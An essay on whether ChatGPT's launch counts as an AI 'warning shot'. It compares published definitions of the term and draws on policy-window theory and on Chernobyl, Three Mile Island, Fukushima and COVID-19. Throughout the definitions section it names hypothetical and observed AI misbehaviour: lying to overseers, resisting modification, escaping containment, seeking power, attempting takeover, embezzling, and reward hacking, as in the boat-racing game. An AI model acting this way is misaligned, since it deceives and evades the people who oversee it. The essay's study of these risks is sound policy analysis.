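# Was ChatGPT a Warning Shot? Harm, Communicated Risk and Capability Demonstrations as Warnings about AI

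## What is a warning shot, and why ask whether ChatGPT was one?

A warning shot is one that a soldier, police officer or ship's crew fires to miss on purpose. The shooter wants the target to stop, turn back or give up, and shows that the next shot could hit. In the eighteenth century, a warship that met an unknown vessel could fire across its bow, and the law of the sea required the other crew to respond by raising their flag. Military pilots still fire bright tracer rounds past aircraft that do not answer the radio.

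In writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event, intended or not, that draws attention to a larger future danger. The usual hope is that a smaller event that is hard to ignore will move governments to act before something far worse happens. Writers disagree about what else the event must involve, especially whether it must do harm. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 is an awkward case for all of them because it hurt few people but drew more attention to AI than any accident had.

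The metaphor fits AI loosely. A real warning shot is fired to send a message, and if all goes well it damages nothing. An AI warning shot has no sender, and in many of the examples writers give, people die. In terms of harm, the literal meaning is closer to a harmless display of power than to a disaster, but usage has moved so far from the literal meaning that this can't settle much. In both cases, the people being warned can misread the signal. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, to signal to it. The submarine's captain and political officer chose to answer with a nuclear torpedo, but the launch needed the consent of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused.

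### Why people want a warning shot

The larger danger in question is catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a global scale, such as a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, in which humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, holds one of the starkest views. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Many people reject that forecast. In September 2026, new warnings from within the AI industry revived the old argument over whether advanced models could escape human control, as ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

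Forecasts like MIRI's have a political weakness even if they are right. They concern systems that do not exist yet, so there are no victims or damage to show legislators. An AI system that disempowers humanity sounds like science fiction and is harder to picture than discrimination by a hiring algorithm. Governments have often acted after an event on dangers that experts had already described. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, states took about five months to conclude two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. People who worry about AI hope for a similar response to an event that does less harm.

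John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, said he hoped that something bad would happen within the year and that AI would undeniably be the cause. Few people in the field talk that way in public, but his hope follows from a common assumption that only visible harm will persuade people. Many have a pandemic in mind. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, attributes this to pandemics being visceral, sudden and unexpected, but notes that investigators might never trace one to AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from.

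Hoping for a warning shot departs from early arguments about AI safety, which often assumed that no useful warning would come and that the world would pass quickly from apparent safety to defeat. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption is weaker now that AI has turned out to advance unevenly, with systems that are strong at some tasks and poor at others. The post is about a narrower kind of event than ChatGPT, a public display of misalignment in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions but falls short of an existential disaster. *Warning Shots*, another essay on the same forum, questions whether societies can still recognize a warning when political groups get their picture of the world from different algorithms.

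### The proposal that brings in ChatGPT

The suggestion that ChatGPT might belong on the list comes from "When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?", a post from about September 2025 in *The Option Space*, a newsletter about AI, geopolitics and international coordination. Reletter's directory entry for *The Option Space* names Edward Kembery and B.A. Bacigal as the newsletter's writers but doesn't attribute this post to either of them. Both work at the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that runs a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the non-profit had recently become independent of its parent organisation.

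The Option Space post adopts a broad definition. Any event counts as a warning shot if it makes extreme future risks salient to policymakers and the public, and there are three routes by which it can do so:

- **Actual harm.** The example is Chernobyl, where the fallout crossed borders and made the danger of nuclear accidents concrete for countries far from the reactor.
- **Communication of potential harm.** The example is the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists had proposed in 1974 that industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, and the discovery of the hole in 1985 gave that old hypothesis public and political urgency.
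- **Capability demonstration.** This is an event that shows what an AI system can do, whether or not anything goes wrong. The example is ChatGPT, which according to the post "arguably" fits.

All three involve an effect on an audience. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a machine to misbehave. A harmless event could therefore qualify if it frightened the right people, and an AI disaster would not qualify if everyone blamed it on something else. The post makes the second point itself, saying that even dramatic harms from AI may not work as warning shots if the public is unprepared to interpret them that way.

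This broad definition suits the post's purpose, which was to compare Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to find out when such events lead to international agreements. A definition limited to disasters would have excluded the ozone hole, which preceded the most successful environmental treaty. But the definition doesn't fit every case well. A footnote acknowledges that Chernobyl is an imperfect example, because a warning shot should point to something larger than itself and one could argue that nuclear accidents hardly get worse.

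The word "arguably" also matters, because the definition requires extreme future *risks* to become salient, whereas according to the post, the release of ChatGPT made AI *capabilities* salient. Someone can be amazed by a new machine without feeling alarmed, or be alarmed only about school essays. The case for counting ChatGPT as a warning shot therefore depends largely on the factual question of whether amazement at it turned into concern about catastrophe.

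### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT is a computer program that holds a conversation in writing. The American company OpenAI released it free on the web on 30 November 2022 and described it as a research preview. A user typed a question or request in ordinary language, and the program wrote a reply within seconds. It could explain a tax rule, draft a letter, or write a sonnet or a short computer program, but it also made things up and stated them in the same confident tone.

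ChatGPT was built on a large language model, a system that learns from a large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it further on human judgements of good and bad answers, so that it would follow instructions and hold a conversation. Little of this was new to specialists. OpenAI had offered software developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. ChatGPT was new mostly in how easy it was to use, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release.

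ChatGPT was launched as a product on 30 November 2022. No one died and nothing broke that day, and the program worked roughly as its makers intended. Governments, researchers and the public then gave AI more attention than years of argument had brought it.

### Salience and policy windows

Two ideas from the study of politics explain why a product launch could matter in this way. The first is salience, which is how much attention people pay to an issue, as distinct from what they believe about it. For example, a family might always have known that their house stands on a flood plain, but only buy insurance the week the river reaches the next street. They buy it because they have started to think about flooding, even though they have learned almost nothing about the odds of a flood.

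ChatGPT probably changed both beliefs and attention. Many of its early users hadn't known that a machine could write so well. An AI researcher who had spent two years with GPT-3 learned less about the technology than about how other people would react to it. The distinction between beliefs and attention matters for the definition because an event can meet the salience test without supplying any new evidence of danger.

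The second idea is the policy window. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe his answer, the multiple streams framework, as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, where people have more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Kingdon pictured three streams that run through government more or less independently:

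- In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention.
- In the policy stream, experts and officials develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them.
- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood make action easier or harder.

A policy window is a short period in which the three come together. Suppose a road bridge collapses. Everyone now agrees that old bridges are a problem, engineers drafted an inspection scheme years ago, and the governor faces an election in the autumn. The scheme may pass within weeks. If the engineers had started drafting it on the day of the collapse, the public would probably have lost interest before they finished. Kingdon saw an important role for policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and money in a cause and use the window to attach their preferred solution to the current problem.

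Political scientists use the term focusing event for a crisis or accident that pushes an issue to the front of the agenda. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports Thomas Birkland's finding that such events do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. ChatGPT appears to have met only some of these conditions. Groups concerned with AI risk existed before November 2022 and had proposals to make, but the launch involved no clear harm for them to point to.

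An event can draw attention to a problem without changing the law. Signé also describes a later refinement by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who split the process into two stages. An agenda window brings a problem and a proposal together, and a separate decision window determines whether the proposal is adopted. Vetoes and party numbers matter at this second stage, so an event can help put a proposal on the agenda that never passes. The Option Space definition of a warning shot concerns only salience, so an event could meet it without changing any policy.

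Ambiguity is perhaps the part of Kingdon's theory that fits AI best. After ChatGPT, a politician could see AI as a threat to jobs, a way to cheat in exams, a field of competition with China or a danger to humanity. Attention to one of these need not increase attention to the others, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, summarised by Signé, examined whether social media discussion of AI shaped the agenda of the US Congress. It found that public attention led policymakers' attention on economic issues but not on ethical ones. Catastrophic risk is not quite either topic, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to doubt that a surge of interest in AI will also raise concern about extinction.

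The Option Space post applies Kingdon's scheme directly and concludes that the release of ChatGPT opened a policy window. This description is reasonable but is weak evidence, because it is easy to look back at a period of activity and call it a window. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge a long-standing criticism that people who apply the framework often fail to define and measure its concepts consistently.

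### What depends on the answer

If ChatGPT counts, the world has already had at least one AI warning shot, and anyone can study the response. That would be valuable because the other cases all come from outside AI. Chernobyl and the ozone hole involved different technologies and a different world order, so analogies from them to AI can fail in many ways. ChatGPT is only one case, but the response to it came from the same companies, and largely the same governments, that would face the next event.

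If ChatGPT wasn't a warning shot, its aftermath shows how governments react to an impressive product, but may reveal little about how they would react to a frightening one. The first true warning shot may have come later, or may still be to come. Neither a disappointing nor an encouraging response to ChatGPT would then be a reason to change our hopes for warning shots.

People who campaign on AI already write as if it were settled whether ChatGPT was a warning shot, but they disagree on the answer. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, treats the "chatGPT moment" as a warning shot in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, but adds that the release had this effect mostly because Elmore had already spent years thinking about AI. On this account, the same event could be a warning shot for some people and not for others. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent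 AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which implies that there has been at least one, whether ChatGPT or something since. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserves the term for major future events that would raise more alarm than anything so far. It does not firmly predict that such events will happen, and argues that the world is unprepared to make full use of them if they do.

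## Which definitions of a warning shot are in use?

Many people who use the phrase "warning shot" have a small disaster in mind. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that every account they had heard of how warning shots would help started with AI causing a small-scale disaster and political will following. The written definitions are more varied. Some depend on how many people's minds an event changes, others depend on what an AI system did, and one covers only global catastrophes. Several were given in passing, in work on another question such as how AI development would unfold. Their wording is often less precise than the arguments people have since built on it.

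### Events that change minds

In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, made an early attempt to define an "AI safety warning shot" while asking for plausible examples on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The definition was an event that makes "a substantial fraction of the relevant human actors", such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI and more supportive of "AI research", which presumably means research on safety. In Kokotajlo's example, someone builds a misaligned system about as clever as a very smart politician. It escapes and tries to take over the world, but people stop it after it has taken over only North Korea.

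"Substantial" is vague, so Kokotajlo later specified that more than half of the relevant people who doubted or dismissed existential risk from AI would have to change their minds. Because this threshold depends on how many sceptics remain, the same incident could pass or fail depending on what came before it. If 80 out of 100 officials dismiss the risk, an event has to persuade at least 41 of them to qualify. But if smaller events have already persuaded 60 of the 80, the next event has to persuade only 11 of the remaining 20, who are probably the hardest to persuade.

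A commenter on the same page replied that this bar was too high. The commenter thought COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics, and that perhaps no event would ever pass it again for any existential risk. With a more ordinary bar, the commenter expected plenty of warning shots, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting, and expected most people to see that there was a serious problem.

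Kokotajlo agreed that events that convince perhaps 10% of sceptics would be worth considering. But the bar was high, Kokotajlo explained, because sceptics could dismiss an embezzling AI as an isolated case and point out that stealing funds is far from taking over the world. Kokotajlo also conceded that the definition should not have covered only single events, since a series of minor ones that gradually persuaded most sceptics would be just as good, and more likely.

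Early in the pandemic, when the exchange took place, Kokotajlo thought it too soon to say whether COVID-19 would qualify, but expected that if it killed millions, most people would come to support spending more on preparedness. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* estimates that the pandemic caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, and finds that societies have since invested surprisingly little in available protections such as stockpiles of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. That doesn't quite refute Kokotajlo, because people can favour preparedness without paying for it. The pandemic could therefore count as a warning shot under a definition based on opinion but not under one based on action.

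Donald Hobson, who also answered Kokotajlo's question, noticed that a definition by effect is broad. A really well-written book on AI safety could have the effect Kokotajlo described, and so could a public campaign. Kokotajlo replied that good books already existed and had helped, but he doubted that one would ever convert more than half of the sceptics. Hobson agreed that one book probably wouldn't, but thought many books and articles over several years might. Kokotajlo's only objection was that a book would persuade too few people. Under the definition, a book that persuaded enough of them would count as a warning shot.

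In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël, a writer on LessWrong, set a similar threshold for a different group, defining a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This is more demanding than Kokotajlo's definition in one respect, because a minister who came to believe that AI could kill everyone but preferred strict licensing to a halt would count towards Kokotajlo's total but not Charbel-Raphaël's. To be useful, the event must also come before a point of no return, after which catastrophe is unavoidable even if nobody has noticed. One researcher told Charbel-Raphaël that it would take an AI gaining control of a data centre to change their mind, but Charbel-Raphaël thought that would probably be too late.

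Some evidence suggests that it is hard to change people's minds this much. Charbel-Raphaël cites a study by Philip Tetlock and others that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They predicted they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% if escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. These are guesses about their own future opinions, and real deaths might affect them more than imagined ones. They may also have assumed that the public would react strongly to the deaths and so reduce the danger, although Charbel-Raphaël doesn't find this explanation convincing. Kokotajlo's wording also leaves it unclear whether someone who goes from 0.1% to 1% has changed their mind.

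Oliver Guest, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023, defined a "Risk Awareness Moment", or Ram, by how worried people have become, without requiring a particular event. A Ram happens when the people whose support is needed have become so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures against them are "possible, though not inevitable". Extreme risks are those that could cause a global catastrophe or worse, whether through accident, misuse or the way AI changes the structure of society. Extreme measures include national regulation, unilateral action by security agencies, and agreements between countries or companies.

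Guest saw two main advantages in the new term. It applies whatever caused the concern, whether an AI failure or a new book, and however quickly the concern grew, whether in a week or over years. Whose concern matters depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried, while a national law might need officials and perhaps voters. A country could therefore have had a Ram for a company agreement but not for a national law. As an example from outside AI, Guest suggested that the Cuban Missile Crisis contributed to a Ram about nuclear weapons.

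### Misbehaviour by AI systems

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used "warning shot" in a different sense in section 6.2 of a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. The report is about systems that gain or keep power in ways their designers didn't intend, which Carlsmith calls misaligned power-seeking. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at foreseeing that someone will stop them, so people will probably see and correct this behaviour in them first. Carlsmith calls those episodes warning shots. For example, a system might lie to humans, break out of a contained environment, acquire resources without permission or tamper with the channel that delivers its rewards.

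Carlsmith's definition does not require anyone to be harmed. Carlsmith expects researchers to provoke much of this behaviour on purpose, in settings they are confident they can control. The definition also does not require anyone outside the laboratory to change their mind. Carlsmith writes that warning shots *should* worry people, because they are evidence about how well the methods used to build the systems work, but an episode that the developers corrected and everyone else ignored would still count as a warning shot.

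Carlsmith's definition is strict in other ways. The system has to be strategically aware, meaning roughly that it understands itself, other people and its situation well enough to plan around them. A footnote rules out GPT-3's false statements. Carlsmith also expects these warnings to become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will catch. Fewer incidents could mean either that engineers had fixed the problem or that the systems had learned to hide it.

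Other researchers think a warning shot has to hurt someone. This view came up in an argument about how similar advanced AI systems will be. In late 2020, Evan Hubinger predicted in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that the advanced systems in use at any one time will be very similar, because copying a system is much cheaper than training a new one. Either nearly all of them will be safe or nearly all won't. If they are all deceptive, they can wait and act together at the best moment, so people are unlikely to get a warning shot about deception.

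Whether that follows depends on what would have counted as a warning. In the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, three of the participants gradually discovered that they had been applying different standards:

- Hubinger defined a warning shot for a problem X as a situation where "a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm due to X". Finding deception in a laboratory test would not be a warning shot for deception. Hubinger compared this to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.
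- Another participant had assumed that someone would have to die or that millions of dollars would have to be lost. This commenter was sure that evidence of danger would be plentiful, and thought the purpose of a warning shot was to wake up people who ignore evidence.
- A third asked whether an event could create "consensus amongst experts". Something that developers caught during training could do that without anyone outside the company being affected.

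The third participant's example was a program that researchers at OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. The participant called this a minor warning shot about getting the reward wrong, but couldn't see why it had been so influential when the lesson was so obvious. Alex Irpan, a researcher whose account appears in the thread, had been annoyed by the example for the same reason. Then Irpan needed a video to illustrate the problem and found this one the most compelling. Specialists learned nothing new from the example, but they could show it to other people, and speakers went on to use it in several presentations.

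In the same thread, a "strong" warning shot is an AI system trying to take over the world and failing, and a "weak" one is any lesser incident. The participant whose definition required deaths or large losses doubted that strong ones would occur, and compared the situation to a mutiny. A captain who suspects the crew of plotting shouldn't expect to see a failed attempt first, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

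The participant who cared about expert consensus said that incidents people shrug off had already happened, and gave a 95% probability to minor ones that lose a company some trust, such as a cleaning robot knowingly sweeping dust under the rug. Acts comparable to crimes, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs, got 90%, major incidents that would be huge news got 60%, and a failed takeover got 20%. These figures assume that AI improves without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of the damage in question are doing a significant amount of work. They are one person's rough guesses, but they show that two people could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether a warning shot is almost certain or unlikely, because they define the term differently.

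### Catastrophes, warning signs and fire alarms

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on warning shots uses a definition that requires far more harm than any of these. It defines a warning shot as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Taken literally, this excludes most of the standard examples. Chernobyl affected many countries but was not a global catastrophe, and the ozone hole was a discovery rather than a catastrophe.

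The page uses a separate term, "warning sign", for any event that raises concern about a particular kind of existential risk, whether or not it is a catastrophe. Its examples are a catastrophic failure by an AI system and two taken from Hobson's reply to Kokotajlo, a public campaign and an exceptionally persuasive book. In an earlier version of the page, the editors described this as a more general sense of "warning shot". They later gave it its own name, though according to the page people still use the two terms interchangeably.

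A fire alarm is a warning sign that creates common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If ten people in a meeting smell smoke, each might privately suspect a fire but stay seated because the others look calm and they don't want to seem foolish. When the bell rings, it adds little to what they know about the fire, but everyone now knows that the others have heard it too, so they can all get up without embarrassment. A warning sign about AI might make a thousand officials privately anxious and still not be a fire alarm, if each believes the others would laugh at their concern.

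The topic page's definition also requires a warning shot to succeed in reducing existential risk. A catastrophe that frightened everyone but led them to do something useless, or to race ahead with a more dangerous technology, would not qualify. Under this definition, nobody could identify a warning shot at the time, because they would need to know how the risk had changed, and this might be impossible to establish even decades later. Guest uses the term more loosely and speaks of warning shots that do or don't bring about political change.

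*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also distinguishes warning shots from successful ones. It defines warning shots as events that could persuade people who are still waiting for more evidence about superintelligence, "often by causing less-than-existential harm". A successful one leads to effective action. The essay's conditions for success include that the event comes early enough, that people believe AI caused it, whether or not it did, and that it turns them against further AI development. An attack that convinced a government to buy more AI for its own defence would fail the last condition, however much it frightened people. The word "often" leaves room for warning shots that do no harm, though the cases the essay examines are mostly pandemics, weapons and cyberattacks.

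### Focusing events in political science

Political scientists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. John Kingdon defined a focusing event broadly, as a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. One of his examples of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which takes detailed X-ray images of the body and came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Kingdon thought that such symbols reinforce something people already vaguely sense and don't usually put an issue on the agenda by themselves.

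Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1997 definition, in which a *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and can reasonably be described as "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". Its harms fall, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

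This wording doesn't require actual damage. A near miss, meaning an event that could have ended in serious harm but didn't, would satisfy the clause about harm, and so might a discovery. But Birkland's (2019) summary of the same definition, in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, omits the possibility of future harm. It describes an event that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community and becomes known to everyone at once. Birkland's research also measured the size of events by such things as deaths and property damage, so most near misses would score close to zero. The 1997 wording supports counting harmless events as warning shots, but not much of the research that followed it does.

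The word "potential" separates an event from its effects, which most of the AI definitions don't do. An observer can check on the day whether an event was sudden, rare and harmful, but Birkland explains that nobody can know how focal it was until its effects have appeared, and suggests looking at the two years afterwards. Political scientists can therefore count the potential focusing events that failed to focus attention. Kokotajlo's definition excludes such failures, because an event that changes too few minds doesn't qualify as a warning shot.

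Birkland would drop symbols and personal experiences from Kingdon's list, since neither happens at a definite time and place. It is less clear whether the term covers new technology. The political scientists Tanya Heikkila and Paul Cairney count major scientific breakthroughs and technological changes among the unexpected incidents that can affect policy. Birkland objects that such changes tend to build up over time, even when they seem sudden.

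The requirements also exclude some enormous events. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, and it unfolded over months and was not confined to one area. It still had a profound effect on the news and on the US Congress. This is a reason for people worried about AI to use the term carefully, since a slow, worldwide process might dominate politics without being a focusing event.

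### Four questions

The table compares the definitions on four points: what kind of event qualifies, how much harm it must do, what effect it must have and on whom, and which larger danger it must point to. It includes the broad definition from the Option Space post, which counts any event that makes extreme future risks salient.

| Definition | Kind of event | Harm | Effect, and on whom | Danger it points to |
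|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2020) | Any | None needed | More than half of relevant sceptics change their minds | Existential risk from AI |
| Hubinger (2020) | Failure of an AI system in real use | Obvious, real-world harm | None needed | The same problem that caused the harm |
| "Strong" warning shot (2020) | Failed attempt by an AI to take over the world | None specified | None needed | Takeover by AI |
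| Carlsmith (2021) | Power-seeking by a weaker AI system | None needed | People see and correct the behaviour | Power-seeking by stronger systems |
| Forum topic page: warning shot | Global catastrophe | Global | Enough concern to lower existential risk | Future catastrophes |
| Forum topic page: warning sign | Any | None needed | More concern, in no particular group | One kind of existential risk |
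| Forum topic page: fire alarm | Any | None needed | Common knowledge of the danger | Existential risk from a technology |
| Guest's Risk Awareness Moment (2023) | A point in time, whatever led to it | None needed | Relevant audiences worry enough to make extreme measures possible | Extreme risks from AI |
| Charbel-Raphaël (2024) | Any | None needed | More than half of policymakers want to stop AI development | Extinction from AI |
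| Option Space post (2025) | Harm, communication or a display of capability | None needed | Salience among policymakers and the public | Extreme future risks |
| Birkland's potential focusing event (1997) | Sudden and relatively rare | Actual or possible | Policymakers and the public learn of it together | Any public problem |

Definitions in the table that require more harm tend to require less effect. Hubinger requires visible damage but doesn't specify a reaction. Kokotajlo, Guest and Charbel-Raphaël require a large reaction, whatever causes it. Only the definition on the forum's topic page requires both a great deal of harm and a useful response, so its warning shots are the rarest in the table. Carlsmith's definition requires neither, so developers could in principle produce warning shots frequently.

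People who agree that a warning shot must have an effect also disagree about whom it must affect. Sceptical researchers, ministers and the general public respond to different things. One LessWrong commenter complained that discussions on the site tend to focus on events that would convince its own readers. That focus makes sense if the plan depends on alarming the staff of AI companies, who often know the arguments already, but the commenter was thinking about governments, which might need a quite different kind of demonstration.

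The differences in the last column affect how each definition treats misuse. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a dangerous virus. Carlsmith wouldn't call the attack a warning shot, because the chatbot did what its user wanted and so gave no evidence that AI systems will seek power for themselves. In Hubinger's scheme, the attack would be a warning shot for misuse but not for deception. Guest's extreme risks include misuse, so the attack could help to bring about a Ram. Kokotajlo wrote a definition that refers to existential risk from AI in general, but explained when pressed that the question was about systems that fail to do what people intend.

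### Disagreements about words and about the world

People who agree on every fact about an event can still disagree about whether it was a warning shot, because they define the term differently. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it lies to its supervisors to avoid being changed. The company publishes the result, specialists are alarmed and nobody is hurt. For Carlsmith this is a clear warning shot. For Hubinger it isn't one, because the model was never in use and did no damage. Kokotajlo's answer would depend on how many sceptics the result convinced, and Charbel-Raphaël's on how many policymakers now wanted to stop.

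In the thread on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger wrote that much of the disagreement might be only a different understanding of the term "warning shot". He accepted that similar AI systems would make it no less likely that developers found problems in the laboratory. A commenter whose definition had required deaths or large losses moved towards the looser one, mainly out of respect for someone who talked to more AI experts. The commenter pointed out that this also changed the probability of a warning shot, although nothing had happened in the world to make one more likely. People who compare forecasts of warning shots without comparing definitions can mistake a difference in definition for a difference in optimism.

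Even after the participants had agreed to talk about obvious, real-world harm, they disagreed about whether deceptive AI might give no warning even if its abilities grew smoothly. They also disagreed about the effect of weak warning shots. One thought minor incidents would make companies and governments only moderately more careful, while another expected them to become much more careful unless they already were. Both disagreements are about facts rather than definitions, and past events can help settle the second because it concerns how institutions behave.

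## When does actual harm make a larger future risk salient?

People usually cite nuclear accidents and pandemics as evidence of how governments would respond to harm from AI. For harm to act as a warning shot, people have to see the damage, agree on what caused it, infer that the same cause could do something worse, and then demand action against the larger danger. Under the Option Space post's broad definition, an event counts as soon as people have made that inference, because extreme future risk is then salient, but most people who hope for a warning shot want the action too.

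### How the process can fail

Serious damage can go largely unnoticed. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* contrasts this with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a company that supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The hackers never touched the pipeline's control systems, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Although the Ukrainian attacks were more sophisticated, the American one disrupted more people's daily lives.

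People can also see the damage and disagree about its cause. It was clear in 2020 that a virus was killing people, but nobody could show whether it had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory, and the two explanations call for different precautions.

With AI, the hardest step is probably inferring from one harm that worse could follow. Suppose AI software that orders drugs for a hospital makes an error that kills 40 patients. The public may blame AI but conclude only that hospitals need better software. People would see the deaths as a warning about extinction only if they believed that much more powerful systems would have the same fault.

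Even people who fear something worse may demand the wrong response. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of a hacking operation. Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defence, an argument for building more AI.

### Three nuclear accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, when pumps failed and a relief valve stuck open. The control room's instruments showed that the valve had closed, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the reactor core partly melted.

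The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that about 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of roughly 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Even a person at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem, about what people in the area absorb from natural sources in a year. The U.S. Department of Energy reports no injuries or deaths.

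About 140,000 people left their homes anyway. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. The NRC rewrote its rules on operator training and emergency planning and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, although weak demand for electricity and high interest rates also contributed. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own procedures, but they negotiated no treaty, because the accident had revealed failures that Americans could fix at home.

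On 26 April 1986, an explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet authorities tried to conceal the accident, and other countries learned of it after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured unusual radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both Cold War blocs belonged, then convened government experts. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks. States adopted both on 26 September 1986. The convention on notifying other countries of accidents took effect a month later, and the one on emergency assistance followed in February 1987.

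States could move this fast partly because the conventions required little of them. A government has to report a release only if it is likely to cross a border and affect safety in another country. Delegates rejected proposals to cover weapons accidents and smaller releases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Neither convention made reactors safer, and states didn't adopt a treaty on plant safety until 1994.

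The delegates could also work from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985 after Three Mile Island prompted it to rethink its role in emergencies. The Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines but still kept quiet about Chernobyl for nearly three days. When reporters asked what difference the new agreement would have made, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

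In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident was rated 7, the highest level on the international scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. The shared rating exaggerates the similarity between the accidents, because the scale has no higher level. Fukushima released considerably less radioactive material than Chernobyl, and much of it fell on the Pacific. This time the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* adds that states later strengthened the way they review one another's performance under the existing conventions.

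### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed far more people than the three accidents combined. UN Geneva (2025) puts the toll at around seven million, and estimates of excess deaths are much higher. In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). In a vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it and none against, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. Eleven abstained, including Russia, Italy and Israel. The United States took no part in the agreement.

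The agreement is still not in force. At least 60 countries must ratify it, as Think Global Health notes, and governments haven't finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. African countries insist that these two kinds of sharing carry equal weight, because they don't want to hand over samples and then wait for charity. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that states can't implement the agreement without the annex. The new target is May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

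### Five conditions for an international response

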